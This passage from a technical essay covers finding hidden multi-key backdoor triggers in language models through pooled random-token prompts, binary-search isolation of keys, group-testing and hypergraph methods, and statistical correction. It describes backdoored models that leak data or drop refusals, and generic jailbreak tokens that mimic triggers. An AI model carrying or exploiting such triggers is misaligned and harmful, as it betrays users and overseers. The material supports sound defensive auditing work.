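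Other observations suggest that a trigger is fairly independent of the text around it. Bullwinkel and colleagues infer that a model processes the trigger nearly in isolation, though less so when the target is insecure code. They base this on the low attention to trigger tokens that their scanner relies on. In *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (2026), the trigger is the number of turns in a conversation, and it still worked at the ninth turn whether the preceding text was short or long. However, these triggers are a single string and a count, whereas a model has to combine information from separated keys before they can act as a trigger.

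Position alone seems to matter little for most trained triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that position had a negligible effect and therefore always puts candidates at the start. *BadTemplate* (2026) reports that triggers work less well in the middle of a sentence than at either end, but in that attack the model follows a hidden instruction about the trigger and was not trained on it.

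The order of a trigger's tokens can matter a great deal. *BadEngram* (2026) plants a six-token trigger in a memory component that responds to sequences of tokens. The trigger worked 97% of the time in its original position, about 94 to 95% when the whole sequence was moved, and 0.08% when the same tokens were reordered. Pools of shuffled tokens would be almost useless for finding it. If two keys have to be next to each other in the right order, a pool of 1,000 tokens tests only 999 pairs, so covering all 10 billion ordered pairs takes at least 10 million pools. Those pools would still cost only about $600, but covering every sequence of three adjacent tokens would cost 100,000 times as much.

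### Several guides in one cell

Geneticists have tried this kind of pooling in human cells. In a CRISPR screen, a short RNA molecule called a guide directs a protein to cut or suppress one gene. Viruses carry the guides into the cells. In a conventional screen, each cell should receive only one guide, and *CRISPR screening in hematology research* (Meyers, Demeyer and Cools, 2023) recommends an average of fewer than 0.3 viruses per cell. At an average of 0.3, about 86% of the infected cells carry a single guide if the viruses spread at random. Perturb-seq is a CRISPR screen that also measures the activity of thousands of genes in each cell, which makes each cell expensive.

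Yao, Binan and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable genetic screening for regulatory circuits using compressed Perturb-seq*, therefore gave cells several random guides at once. They targeted 598 genes in human immune cells exposed to a bacterial toxin. The pooled screen had 24,192 cells with an average of 2.50 guides each, and the conventional comparison screen had 66,283 cells with an average of 1.13. The pooled screen cost about a third as much.

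The cheaper screen also found fewer effects, as Yao and colleagues expected from its size, so its lower cost alone doesn't show that pooling is more efficient. For a fairer comparison, they took the 8,448 cells with at least three guides. Measuring effects as accurately as these cells did took about twice as many conventional cells. Their estimate of a tenfold saving also includes the gain from a new statistical method. About 3,200 pooled cells analysed with this method were as informative as 36,000 conventional cells analysed with older methods.

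The mathematics behind this is compressed sensing. If only a small number k of n genes affect a trait and their effects add up, the number of random combinations needed to find them grows with k log n rather than n. Yao and colleagues assume that the effects of several guides in the same cell add up on a logarithmic scale. This assumption held well enough that effects estimated from pooled cells had a correlation of 0.80 with those from conventional cells.

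The keys of a conjunctive trigger have no separate effects to add, so an auditor can't expect the same mathematics to apply unchanged. Random combinations still bring more pairs together. A cell with one guide contains no pairs, a cell with three guides contains three pairs, and a cell with four guides contains six.

In the experiment, this helped only when genes were grouped. Neither screen had enough cells to detect an interaction between any two particular genes, since 598 genes form 178,503 pairs. Yao and colleagues then grouped the genes by function and looked for interactions within each group. For an average group, 87 cells in the pooled screen contained guides for two of its genes, compared with 30 in the conventional screen. The pooled screen revealed three groups with significant interactions, while the much larger conventional screen revealed none. In two of the three groups, single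 guides had no significant effect on the response in question.

The group also tried putting several cells, most with one guide each, into the same droplet and reading them together. This measures an average over the cells, so each guide's effect becomes weaker with more cells, and adding cells per droplet did not improve performance. The average also can't reveal interactions between guides in different cells. Putting more guides in each cell did improve performance, and four or more worked best. A pool of tokens in one prompt resembles a cell with several guides, because the model processes the tokens in the same computation.

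Wang (2021), in *Single-cell normalization and association testing unifying CRISPR screen and gene co-expression analyses*, warns that crowding has side effects in cells too, because guides in the same cell can compete for the protein they all depend on. One guide then weakens another, and genes that the first guide never targeted appear to respond to it. The experiment also used 2.5 guides per cell, far fewer than 1,000 tokens per prompt, so it supports pooling in general more than any particular pool size.

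### Building the pools

A single strange word can change a model's answer, and a thousand random tokens may change it so much that every pool's output diverges widely from the ordinary one. Looking for the same answer across different carriers can also give false positives, because the model may respond to the strange text with the same request for clarification each time. Pooling therefore works best with a suspected target output, perhaps one that BAIT has recovered.

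Some tokens also set off the target without being keys. In Hughes and colleagues' sweep, many high-scoring candidates were general-purpose jailbreaks, strings that weaken a model's refusals whether or not anyone has planted a trigger. If one token in a thousand sets off the target this way, 63% of pools of 1,000 contain at least one. The auditor should first test every token alone and examine any that set off the target. This costs about $1 per carrier for the whole vocabulary. The auditor can then leave those tokens out of the pools.

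The length of a pool can set off a trigger too. In one test in *MetaBackdoor*, a model trained to leak data in long conversations attempted the leak in 1% of conversations below 500 tokens and 78% of those above 700. A pool of 1,000 tokens would set off such a trigger whatever it contained, and the auditor would notice because pools of harmless filler would set it off as well. If the trigger is a word plus a minimum length, pooling works better than short tests because the pool supplies the length.

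If the auditor sends text instead of token numbers, the model's tokeniser may merge neighbouring candidates, so that "in" and "stead" become the single token "instead". A comma or line break between candidates usually prevents this, but it doubles the length of the pool, may add to the dilution, and separates keys that have to be adjacent. Sending token numbers directly avoids merging where the interface allows it. Otherwise, the auditor can run the finished text through the tokeniser and reshuffle if any candidates have merged.

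Each pool should have its own random order so that no key is always in an unfavourable position. If a two-key trigger needs a certain order, about half of the pools containing both keys will have them in that order. If a trigger has one key in the instruction and the other in the message, the auditor has to split the pool between the two places. With 500 different tokens in each, a prompt has a 1 in 40,000 chance of having both keys in the right places, so the search takes four times as many prompts as with an unsplit pool.

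Coherent text disturbs the model less than a list of random tokens. An auditor could ask another model to write paragraphs that contain the chosen candidates, or use existing documents. However, each prompt would then test fewer combinations. An article of 1,000 tokens might contain 400 different ones, which make about 80,000 pairs, compared with about 500,000 for 1,000 different random tokens. Most of the article's tokens would also be common words that other articles have already covered, and rare pairs from unrelated subjects would hardly ever occur. A reasonable compromise is to use random tokens for most of the search and written text for a shortlist, which has few enough combinations that testing fewer per prompt is acceptable.

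Small pools are still worthwhile for testing a shortlist of tokens. Suppose a model can handle only 20 candidates per prompt. Testing 3.5 million random pools of 20 from a shortlist of 2,000 tokens gives a 95% chance that at least one pool includes a given triple. This costs about $40, compared with $13,000 for testing each triple separately.

The auditor still needs several carriers, but should draw a new pool and a new carrier for every prompt rather than run each pool in five carriers. Nearly all pools lack the keys, so repeating them mostly wastes prompts. If a trigger fires in half of the carriers, running each pool five times takes about 2.6 times as many prompts for the same chance of success. Only pools that fire need further runs, in other carriers and in a new order, before the auditor looks for which of their tokens are responsible.

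The same reasoning weakens the case for geometric designs. An auditor can cover every pair repeatedly by running such a design several times and reassigning tokens to groups each time. *Generalized covering designs and clique coverings* (2010) describes designs that cover each set at least λ times. If the trigger fires in half of the pools that contain it, five rounds of the design for pairs take 51,510 prompts and have a 97% chance of finding it. Random pools need about 69,000 prompts for the same chance. At the best pool size under dilution, where a two-key trigger fires only 14% of the time, the design needs only 4% fewer prompts than random pools.

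Repeated coverage takes fewer extra random pools than one might expect. Covering every pair at least five times takes about 350,000 random pools, compared with 220,000 for covering each pair once, according to a formula in *Threshold Progressions in a Variety of Covering and Packing Contexts* (2018). The geometric design is better for an auditor who wants a guarantee that every pair has been tested. For most searches, random pools are nearly as efficient and much easier to adapt when the first results suggest a different pool size.

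## Finding the responsible tokens in a prompt that fires

An auditor who has seen a pool of 1,000 tokens fire on a three-key trigger still has to find which of the pool's 166 million triples is responsible. The auditor may have needed 3 million prompts to find such a pool by testing random ones, but about 30 more are enough to identify the keys.

The auditor lists the tokens in a fixed order and tests prefixes of the list, such as its first 500 tokens:

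1. Find the shortest prefix that fires by binary search. Test the first half of the list. If it fires, the shortest firing prefix is at most that long, and otherwise it is longer. Each test halves the range of possible lengths.
2. Record the last token of this prefix as a key, because the prefix fires with it and not without it.
3. Test the recorded keys without the other candidates. If they fire, stop.
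4. Otherwise, keep the recorded keys in every prompt and repeat the search on the tokens before the newest key.

Suppose the pool is "violet, copper, under, seven, maple, river, tide, grain", and the trigger needs both "copper" and "maple":

| Test | Candidates in the prompt | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | violet, copper, under, seven | nothing | The shortest firing prefix has more than four tokens |
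| 2 | violet, copper, under, seven, maple, river | fires | It has five or six |
| 3 | violet, copper, under, seven, maple | fires | It has five, so "maple" is a key |
| 4 | maple | nothing | At least one key comes before "maple" |
| 5 | violet, copper, maple | fires | The next key is "violet" or "copper" |
| 6 | violet, maple | nothing | "copper" is a key |
| 7 | copper, maple | fires | No other keys are necessary |

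Removing one token at a time would take eight tests here, hardly more than a binary search. With 1,000 tokens it would take 1,000 tests, whereas a binary search takes at most ten for each key, because 2^10 is 1,024. Finding three keys therefore takes about 30 tests, plus three for step 3. No method can do much better, because 27 yes-or-no answers have only 134 million possible outcomes, too few to tell 166 million triples apart. At the small-model price, the whole search costs about a fifth of a cent.

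The search assumes that adding tokens never switches the behaviour off. Dilution violates this assumption but does little harm, because a trigger that fired among 1,000 tokens should also fire among fewer. Tokens that block the behaviour cause more trouble. If "river" blocks it and "tide" cancels the block, the search may record "tide" as a key, even though the trigger works when both words are absent. The recorded set still fires, because step 3 continues the search until it does. The auditor can then leave out each recorded token in turn and discard any that makes no difference.

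Programmers use a similar search, called delta debugging, to reduce an input that crashes a program to the part responsible. The standard version cuts the input into two segments and tests each one alone. If neither causes the crash, it tests the input with one segment removed, then moves on to smaller segments. *SkillReducer* (2026), which shortens instructions for AI agents, relies on the same assumption that adding parts never switches the result off, and on the guarantee that every part left at the end is necessary. Standard delta debugging is less suited to scattered keys, because three randomly placed keys all fall in the same half only a quarter of the time.

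*DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied delta debugging to harmless prompts that language models refuse. It tested six models, using only their answers. For the question "How do I kill a python process running in the background?", the search isolated the word "kill", and the model answered when "terminate" replaced it. Rewriting the isolated fragments reduced refusals by 69% on average across collections of such prompts, so the search usually seems to have found a real cause. But the fragments were short phrases such as "convincing hoaxes", whereas the keys of a conjunctive trigger may be far apart.

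### Deleting tokens turns AND into OR

In the prefix search, the choice of each prompt depends on the previous results. An auditor who can run many prompts at once may prefer to choose them all in advance. Ordinary group testing offers many ways to do this, but it assumes that one special item is enough to make a test positive (an OR), whereas a trigger fires only when all its tokens are present (an AND).

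*Non-adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs with Queries* (Austhof, Reyzin and Tani, 2025) shows how to convert the search for keys into ordinary group testing. If a firing pool contains only one trigger, deleting a set of tokens stops the behaviour exactly when that set contains at least one key. A deletion that stops the behaviour is therefore equivalent to a positive result in group testing, so any group-testing method works on the deleted sets with the same number of tests and rounds. *On Multistage Learning a Hidden Hypergraph* (D'yachkov, Vorobyev and colleagues, 2016) had already used this conversion in a proof.

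One simple method is to delete a random quarter of the pool in each prompt. If the prompt still fires, the auditor can clear all the deleted tokens. With three keys, all of them survive the deletion 42% of the time, so each prompt has about a 10.5% chance of clearing any given harmless token. After about 90 prompts, there is a 95% chance that only the three keys remain. This takes three times as many prompts as the prefix search, but they can all run at the same time and cost about half a cent in total.

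Deleting a quarter of the tokens is best for three keys, and in general the best share to delete for k keys is 1/(k + 1). The auditor doesn't know k yet, but a wrong guess adds few prompts. For five keys, deleting a quarter takes about 160 prompts, while deleting the ideal sixth takes about 140.

### Several triggers in one pool

The conversion fails if the pool contains two triggers, because deleting a key of one leaves the other intact. This should be rare in random pools. If a pool of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 contains one two-key trigger, the chance that it also contains a particular second one is about 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 100 if the two share a key. Pools drawn from a shortlist are more likely to contain two triggers.

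Austhof and colleagues give a test for whether the pool contains more than one trigger. For three-key triggers, the auditor makes new prompts by keeping each token with 72% probability. A single trigger survives intact in 37% of these prompts, but if there are two or more triggers, at least one survives in 47% or more. A few hundred prompts can distinguish these rates if an intact trigger always fires. If it doesn't, the auditor first has to measure how often the full pool fires and scale both rates by that frequency.

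Mathematicians call the general problem "learning a hidden hypergraph". A hypergraph is a set of points joined by edges, like an ordinary graph, except that an edge can join any number of points instead of just two. Here the tokens are the points and each trigger is an edge. A test shows whether a set of tokens contains at least one complete edge, but not which one.

D'yachkov and colleagues solve this by finding one key at a time, with a binary search like the one above. They then test combinations of the recorded keys to see which ones form complete triggers. To look for another trigger, they delete one key from every known trigger and test the rest of the pool. For s triggers with at most l keys each, among t tokens, this takes about

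s × l × log₂ t

tests when t is very large, and no method can do better in the worst case. For five triggers with three keys each among 1,000 tokens, the formula gives about 150 tests.

The formula omits tests whose number doesn't depend on t, and for a pool of 1,000 tokens these can outnumber the rest. An undiscovered trigger may share keys with the known ones, so deleting one key from each known trigger may destroy it too. To rule out a sixth trigger, the auditor may have to try all 3^5 = 243 ways of deleting one key from each of the five known three-key triggers. With many large triggers, a large number of tests is unavoidable. *A Fast Hierarchical Splitting Approach for Non-Adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs* (Pham and Ta, 2026) cites a lower bound by Angluin and Chen, which is of the order of (2s/l)^(l/2) tests for s triggers with up to l keys each. For 100 triggers with up to ten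 keys each, that is 3.2 million tests.

Choosing all the tests in advance takes many more tests when there are several triggers. According to D'yachkov and colleagues, the number grows at least as fast as s^(l+1)/log s for a fixed l. For three-key triggers, doubling the number of triggers multiplies this bound by almost 16, but only doubles the number of tests in the step-by-step search. Even for pairs, Austhof and colleagues cite a lower bound proportional to s² log t, up to a limit of about t². A prompt that fires because of one trigger gives no information about the others. To learn about a particular trigger, the auditor needs prompts that contain all of its keys but no other complete trigger, and a fixed design has to include such prompts for every possible arrangement of triggers.

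These bounds apply to the worst case, and random triggers are easier to find. Pham and Ta study three-key triggers in which every triple has the same small chance of being a trigger, independently. They divide the tokens into blocks, test random unions of blocks, and discard every combination of blocks that appears together in a prompt that did not fire. They then split the remaining blocks into thirds and continue down to single tokens. All the prompts are fixed in advance, and their number is proportional to m log t, where m is the expected number of triggers. Austhof and colleagues had already reached this number, but their method has to check every triple in the pool against the results. Pham and Ta avoid checking every triple when there are few enough triggers.

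Random triples are a poor model of planted triggers. Under that model, the expected number of triggers grows with the number of tokens, while an attacker may plant only one. If there are several, they probably share a structure. Suppose an attacker accepts any of five words for each of three keys. That makes 125 triggers from only 15 words, and each word belongs to 25 of them. In contrast, 125 random triples from a vocabulary of 100,000 would involve about 375 different tokens and hardly overlap. A guarantee for random triples therefore does not cover structured triggers, which are the most plausible reason for one model to have many.

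### Keys with synonyms

*Concomitant Group Testing* (Bui and Scarlett, 2023) covers the case where there are several separate sets of items and a test is positive if it contains at least one item from each set. For a trigger, each set would hold the interchangeable forms of one key. One set might contain "instantly" and "immediately", and another "frankly" and "honestly".

Bui and Scarlett first find one working combination, with one item from each set. An auditor can do this with the prefix search, which also works when the pool contains synonyms. Bui and Scarlett then keep all but one of these items fixed and look for other items that can replace the remaining one. If "frankly" is always in the prompt, a pool fires whenever it contains any form of the other key, which is again an ordinary OR.

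This lets the auditor search the whole vocabulary for synonyms with few prompts. With "frankly" fixed, 100 pools of 1,000 tokens cover all 100,000 candidates for the other key, and a binary search of ten prompts finds each synonym. If each key has five forms, the auditor needs about 300 prompts in total, compared with about 30,000 to find the first pair with random pools. If the trigger weakens among so many tokens, the auditor can use smaller pools. Halving the pool size only doubles the number of pools, because just one key is missing.

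Treating every combination as a separate trigger would ignore this structure and could require many more tests. For two sets with at most five items each, a fixed design that must always succeed needs a number of tests proportional to about 5³ = 125, while Bui and Scarlett calculate that general hypergraph methods need a number proportional to about 25³ = 15,625, apart from logarithmic factors. Their model assumes that tests are always correct and that every item in a set works equally well. Real synonyms may set off a trigger at different rates, so an auditor should measure the rate for each one found.

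### SPEX and ProxySPEX

Group testing records only whether each prompt fires. *SPEX* instead uses a number, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. It takes one prompt, masks many sets of its words, and fits a Walsh-Hadamard expansion to the results.

The choice of masks makes it possible to find these interactions without listing all the combinations. One set of masks sorts the possible terms into 256 groups and measures the sum of each group. Since few terms are large, many groups contain only one large term. Further masks flip the sign of a term depending on which words it involves, and the pattern of signs identifies the words. The pattern is an error-correcting code, like those used in radio links, so a few wrong signs do no harm. SPEX does all this with three different groupings. The number of prompts is roughly

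3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ n

for n words, where the 5 is approximately the largest number of words in an interaction. This comes to about 38,000 prompts for 1,000 words, which is about the longest input the method can handle.

One test used a variant of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92% of the time. A method that scores words separately attributed the error mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found an interaction between "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. An auditor would look for the same kind of dependence between separated words.

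Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, used about a tenth as many prompts as SPEX, which by their count needs about 20,000 for an input with 100 parts. ProxySPEX masks random sets of words, trains gradient-boosted trees (a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) to predict the readout, and then extracts the interactions from the trees. This works well if the interactions are hierarchical, meaning that the smaller sets of words within a large interaction also have large terms. In two tasks, on average more than 80% of the sets obtained by removing one word from an important interaction were also important. The trees performed poorly on artificial functions with only five-way terms.

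A pure AND is perfectly hierarchical in the Walsh-Hadamard expansion, which Butler and colleagues use to measure hierarchy, because every combination of the keys has an equally large term. In the Möbius expansion, by contrast, the AND has a single term with nothing below it. The practical limit is how often the masked prompts fire. If each mask hides half of the words, a three-key trigger survives in one prompt out of eight, but a ten-key trigger survives in only one out of 1,024, so the trees have few firing prompts to learn from. An XOR would break the hierarchy assumption even with few keys, since its joint term has no lower-order terms except the constant.

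Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*, recover the Möbius terms directly, using a step-by-step search based on group testing. Finding s interactions of at most d inputs among n takes on the order of s × d × log(n/d) tests. The method needs a readout to which each interaction adds its own contribution, such as a count of the complete triggers in the prompt. A firing rate is unsuitable because it can't exceed 100%, even when the prompt contains two triggers for the same behaviour. Noise is also a concern, because according to the SPEX paper, it makes an earlier group-testing algorithm that Kang and colleagues used for the same purpose fail in practice.

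SPEX and ProxySPEX both explain a prompt that the auditor already has. If that prompt lacks one of the keys, every masked version lacks it too, and there is no trigger response to explain, so neither method can find the first prompt that fires. For a firing pool with a single conjunctive trigger, SPEX would also use over 1,000 times as many prompts as the prefix search. These methods are more useful when the firing prompt is an ordinary text, perhaps from a log, and the response depends on its words in a more complicated way. For instance, some words may weaken the behaviour or add to it only slightly.

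### When the model does not always respond

The group-testing counts assume that a prompt fires if and only if it contains all the keys. But Huang and colleagues' triggers in LLaMA-30B fired on only about half of the prompts that contained both keys. The prefix search needs some protection against such failures, and the two kinds of error have very different consequences.

Suppose the last key is token 600 and the first 750 tokens fail to fire by chance. The search then looks for the key between positions 751 and 1,000 and wrongly records token 751. But it continues with the first 750 tokens, which still contain every key, so it can still find them all. Leaving out each recorded token in turn then shows that token 751 is unnecessary. The mistake adds about ten tests. A false firing is more serious because if the first 500 tokens appear to fire, the search discards token 600, and no later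 test can contain the whole trigger.

An auditor should therefore confirm a firing before discarding any tokens. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) use delta debugging to shorten the worked examples in prompts for six models. They accept a shorter version only if it gives the right results twice, and treat unstable results as unresolved. On average they removed 65% of the text without changing the output they were checking. For gemma-2-9b, they removed 63% when the model always output the most likely token and 73% when it sampled with some randomness, so the shortest version a search finds may not be the only one.

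Repeating each step reduces both kinds of error, but the right rule for combining the runs depends on how often the full trigger fires. If it fires 90% of the time, a majority vote over nine runs misses it less than 0.1% of the time. If it fires only half the time, a majority vote misses it about half the time, however many runs there are. When false firings never occur, the auditor can instead run each prompt up to ten times and stop at the first firing. This misses a trigger that fires half the time in about one step in a thousand.

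If the behaviour also appears in 2% of runs without the trigger, the auditor can run each prompt 20 times and require at least four firings. This rule misses a trigger with a 50% firing rate 0.13% of the time and detects one that is absent 0.06% of the time. A search with 30 steps then has about a 97% chance of making no errors. It takes 600 prompts and costs about four cents.

The repeats should use different carriers, because a model that always picks the likeliest token will normally give the same answer to the same prompt. The auditor can also run the full pool in many carriers first and keep those in which it fires. If dilution weakens the trigger, the early steps need the most repeats. In the illustrative formula for dilution, a two-key trigger at the best pool size fires 14% of the time in the full pool, 37% with half of the tokens left, and 61% with a quarter left.

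Backtracking catches errors that repeated tests miss. Throughout the search, the longer of the two current prefixes should fire and the shorter one should not, so the auditor retests both every few steps. If the longer one doesn't fire, an earlier firing was probably false, and the search returns to the last prefix that fired reliably. If the shorter one fires, an earlier test missed this, and the search should continue among shorter prefixes.

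Random deletions need no special rule for missed firings, because the auditor clears tokens only when a prompt fires. If the trigger fires half the time, the auditor needs about 180 prompts instead of 90. False firings could clear a key by mistake, so if they occur, the auditor should count the firings among prompts that omit each token instead of clearing a token after one firing. With 600 prompts and a 2% rate of false firings, about 33 of the prompts that omit a given harmless token fire, compared with about three of those that omit a key. This difference is large enough to separate harmless tokens from keys reliably, and the method takes no more prompts than the step-by-step search.

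Some fixed designs also guarantee a correct result despite a limited number of errors. Bui, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and error-tolerant schemes for non-adaptive complex group testing*, developed one partly for diseases that require a combination of genes. Its underlying design has at least z tests for every distinction the results must settle, and it tolerates up to (z − 1)/2 wrong results. Tolerating two errors therefore requires z = 5, and a bound they cite on the number of tests in the underlying design grows in proportion to z. The scheme is better suited to a model that makes occasional mistakes than to one that misses half of all firings, whose errors grow with the number of tests.

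Deleting tokens also shortens the prompt, moves the remaining tokens, and may let neighbouring tokens merge. A trigger that requires a minimum length, like those in *MetaBackdoor*, would stop firing even if its word were still there. SPEX and ProxySPEX avoid this by replacing each masked word with a placeholder. If a model has no suitable placeholder, an auditor can use tokens from pools that did not fire, selecting them at random for each run so that no particular filler token affects the result. Deletion is still better for most triggers because it reduces dilution, which filler does not. If the behaviour disappears when the auditor deletes some tokens but returns when filler replaces them, the trigger probably depends on length or position as well as on its keys.

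## Separating real triggers from false hits

A set of tokens that triggers the target behaviour in a search may not be a planted trigger. The behaviour may have appeared by chance, in which case it will probably disappear on a second test. Statistical corrections address such chance results. The tokens may also really cause the behaviour, but for an ordinary reason. Repeating the test can't rule this out, so the auditor also needs comparisons with other words and other models.

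### Correcting for billions of tests

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if the tokens have no effect. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens contains about 5 billion pairs, so accepting every pair with a p-value below 0.05 would produce about 250 million false hits. The strictest remedy is to control the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false hit in the whole search. The Bonferroni correction keeps this rate below 0.05 by dividing 0.05 by the number of tests, so each pair needs a p-value below 10^−11.

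A strong trigger passes this limit easily. Suppose harmless pairs show the target behaviour on 1% of prompts. A harmless pair would then fire on six out of six prompts with a probability of 10^−12, so six prompts are enough for a trigger that always fires. For a trigger that fires half the time, the auditor can use 30 prompts and require at least ten firings. A harmless pair would meet that requirement with a probability of about 2.5 × 10^−13, and the trigger would meet it 98% of the time.

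Pooling also reduces the number of tests. If the readout is wrong 1% of the time, 30,000 random pools produce about 300 false hits, while only about three of the pools contain both keys of a two-key trigger. Rerunning every pool that fires twice more, in new carriers, reduces the 300 false hits to an expected 0.03. A harmless pool has a one-in-a-million chance of firing three times in a row, which is below the Bonferroni limit for 30,000 tests (1.7 × 10^−6). If the trigger fires only half the time, the auditor can require at least four firings in 20 reruns, as in the search for the keys. This leaves an expected 0.013 false hits, and the reruns cost about 36 cents.

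These calculations assume that errors on different prompts are independent. But a classifier that mislabels a certain kind of answer will mislabel it again, so someone should also read the model's answers for the remaining pools.

### Why the false discovery rate means less in an audit

Geneticists often control the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false findings among all those reported. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank i with i × q/m, where m is the number of tests and q the acceptable share. It finds the last rank at which the p-value is within its limit, and accepts everything up to that rank. With 1,000 tests and q = 0.05, the smallest p-values might look like this:

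| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| 2 | 0.00004 | 0.00005 | 0.00010 |
| 3 | 0.00012 | 0.00005 | 0.00015 |
| 4 | 0.00018 | 0.00005 | 0.00020 |
| 5 | 0.00090 | 0.00005 | 0.00025 |

Bonferroni accepts two results and Benjamini–Hochberg accepts four, if all the later p-values are above their limits.

This suits a field with many true interactions. *Benchmarking genetic interaction scoring methods for identifying synthetic lethality* (Ajmal, Nandi and colleagues, 2025) uses two reference lists of related gene pairs. A pair is synthetic lethal if a cell can survive losing either gene but not both. One list classifies 3.5% of its 3,634 pairs as synthetic lethal, and the other 0.92% of its 48,095. A geneticist who reports 200 interactions can accept ten false ones, because the rest still make a useful map. It is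 also less certain which interactions are real than it would be in an audit. Of the 2,347 pairs that appear on both lists, 61 are classified as synthetic lethal in both and 64 in only one. The paper compares five scoring methods on five screens, and no method was the best on all of them.

An audited model may have one trigger or none. If it has none, every hit is false, so the share of false hits is 100% when the auditor reports anything and zero otherwise. The false discovery rate is the expected value of this share, so it equals the probability of reporting anything, which is the family-wise error rate. If the model has one trigger, a single false hit means that at least half of the reported hits are false. Keeping the false discovery rate at 5% therefore limits the probability of any false hit to 10%.

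The procedure can also let through many false findings if the auditor counts firings instead of interactions. A two-key trigger makes every triple that contains both keys fire, which is 99,998 triples in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. These all count as true findings, so a 5% rate of false findings would allow about 5,000 unrelated false ones. Testing for a three-way interaction avoids this because the interaction is zero when two of the tokens alone cause the triple to fire.

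### Reusing prompts and stopping early

Candidates look better than they are on the prompts used to select them. Suppose an auditor tries 100,000 tokens in the same five carriers, and the target follows a harmless token 10% of the time. By luck, the target will follow about one harmless token in all five carriers. In 50 new carriers, the target would follow that token only about five times.

As in a two-stage screen, the final test therefore needs new carriers. The multiple-testing correction then has to cover only the candidates in that test, however many combinations the search tried. With 20 candidates, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0025 instead of 10^−11.

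An auditor who checks the p-value after every prompt and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05 will also flag far more than 5% of harmless token combinations. A running score avoids this problem. It starts at 1, and after each prompt the auditor multiplies it by the probability of the result if the tokens are a trigger, divided by its probability if they are harmless. Suppose a trigger produces the behavior half the time and harmless tokens produce it 1% of the time. The auditor then multiplies the score by 0.5/0.01 = 50 when the behavior appears and by 0.5/0.99 ≈ 0.505 when it doesn't. If the tokens are harmless, the chance that the score reaches X is at most 1/X, no matter how long the testing continues.

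For 5 billion pairs, the auditor can require a score of 10^11. Seven firings in a row reach that score, and a trigger that fires half the time usually reaches it within about 20 prompts. The auditor can also stop testing any pair at any point, since this can cause misses but no additional false hits.

Ideas that come up during the audit also need a share of the error budget. One simple rule is to test the first new idea at 0.025 and the next at 0.0125, halving the limit each time so that the limits never add up to more than 0.05.

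### How a screen of human genes called its hits

In *The genetic interaction map of the human solute carrier superfamily*, Wolf, Leippe and colleagues (2025) looked for interactions among genes for transporters, the proteins that move substances across cell membranes. They disabled each of the 33,153 possible pairs of 258 such genes in colon cancer cells, using 18 combinations of guide RNAs per pair. After three weeks, they measured how much the abundance of cells missing each pair had changed and compared this with the change predicted from losing each gene alone. They used a logarithmic scale, on which independent effects add up.

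A pair counted as a hit if it differed from the prediction by more than 0.3 (about 23%) and had an adjusted p-value below 0.1 in each of three replicates. The p-values were adjusted with a later relative of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. This gave 228 interactions, or 0.69% of the pairs. The p-value limit is lenient, but a chance error has to recur in all three replicates to count as a hit. If 1% of harmless pairs passed each replicate independently, the expected number passing all three would be only 0.03 out of 33,153.

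Another filter dealt with genes that the cells badly need. If losing one gene already stops the cells from growing, losing a second can do little more harm, so the second loss falsely appears to compensate for the first. Wolf and colleagues accepted such a pair only if the double loss did less harm than either single loss. Even so, 159 of the 228 interactions involved six genes with large effects of their own. Tokens could behave the same way, so an auditor should check whether one strong token accounts for many of the hits.

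Wolf and colleagues then repeated the screen with a different gene-cutting protein and found 169 interactions, only 12 of which involved the six genes. Outside those genes, only 14 pairs were hits in both screens, and the interaction scores had a correlation of 0.42. By contrast, scores from a small screen with the first protein had a correlation of 0.91 with those from the large one. The replicates had guarded against chance errors but could not rule out effects specific to one protein or cell line. Wolf and colleagues still consider hits from a single screen robust, because their scoring was strict and known pairs behaved as expected. They attribute part of the disagreement to missed interactions.

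Rerunning a hit with the same type of carrier is the auditor's equivalent of a replicate in a genetic screen. A better check also changes the style of the carriers, the sampling settings and the readout.

### Tokens that release the behaviour without being triggers

A vocabulary sweep shows how many ordinary causes can produce hits in a screen. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues described a sweep of 12,000 random tokens and a short list of suspected triggers. (The later paper, *ToxScreen*, used about 24,000 tokens.) They knew the target behaviours, such as answering harmful requests that the model would normally refuse, and measured how often each candidate released the behaviour on prompts outside the training data.

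In several models the planted trigger worked almost every time. But many other tokens also had high success rates, and in Qwen3-4B the planted trigger ranked only in the middle. The training had apparently made the models easier to jailbreak in general, so many different additions to a prompt could overcome their refusals.

In the paper's test on Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger ranked first, releasing the behaviour 97% of the time, but the median random token also released it 53% of the time. In one Qwen3-4B model, trained to label harmful messages as safe, 97% of random tokens already produced the wrong label, so the trigger's first place there is uninformative. Elsewhere the trigger ranked 23rd or 345th. No significance threshold would remove the competing tokens, because they really do raise the rate. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a conference abstract about what seems to be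 the same project, concludes that searching a poisoned model for backdoors is likely to find jailbreaks instead.

Hughes and colleagues also tried GCG, a gradient search that replaces one token at a time in a five-token string to make an answer beginning "Sure, here is" more likely. It found generic jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A variant that also pushed the model's activations away from refusal found stronger jailbreaks, but still no triggers. This makes sense, since both methods search for any string that produces the behaviour, and there are many more jailbreaks than triggers.

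Their most promising filter uses the curvature of the model. They take a number B that describes how strongly the model's activations point towards refusal, and measure how much a small change to the prompt alters the influence of the weights on B. In mathematical terms, this is the largest singular value, σ₁, of the matrix of second derivatives of B with respect to the weights and the input. For each candidate they calculate

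ρ = σ₁ (prompt with the candidate) / σ₁ (prompt without it).

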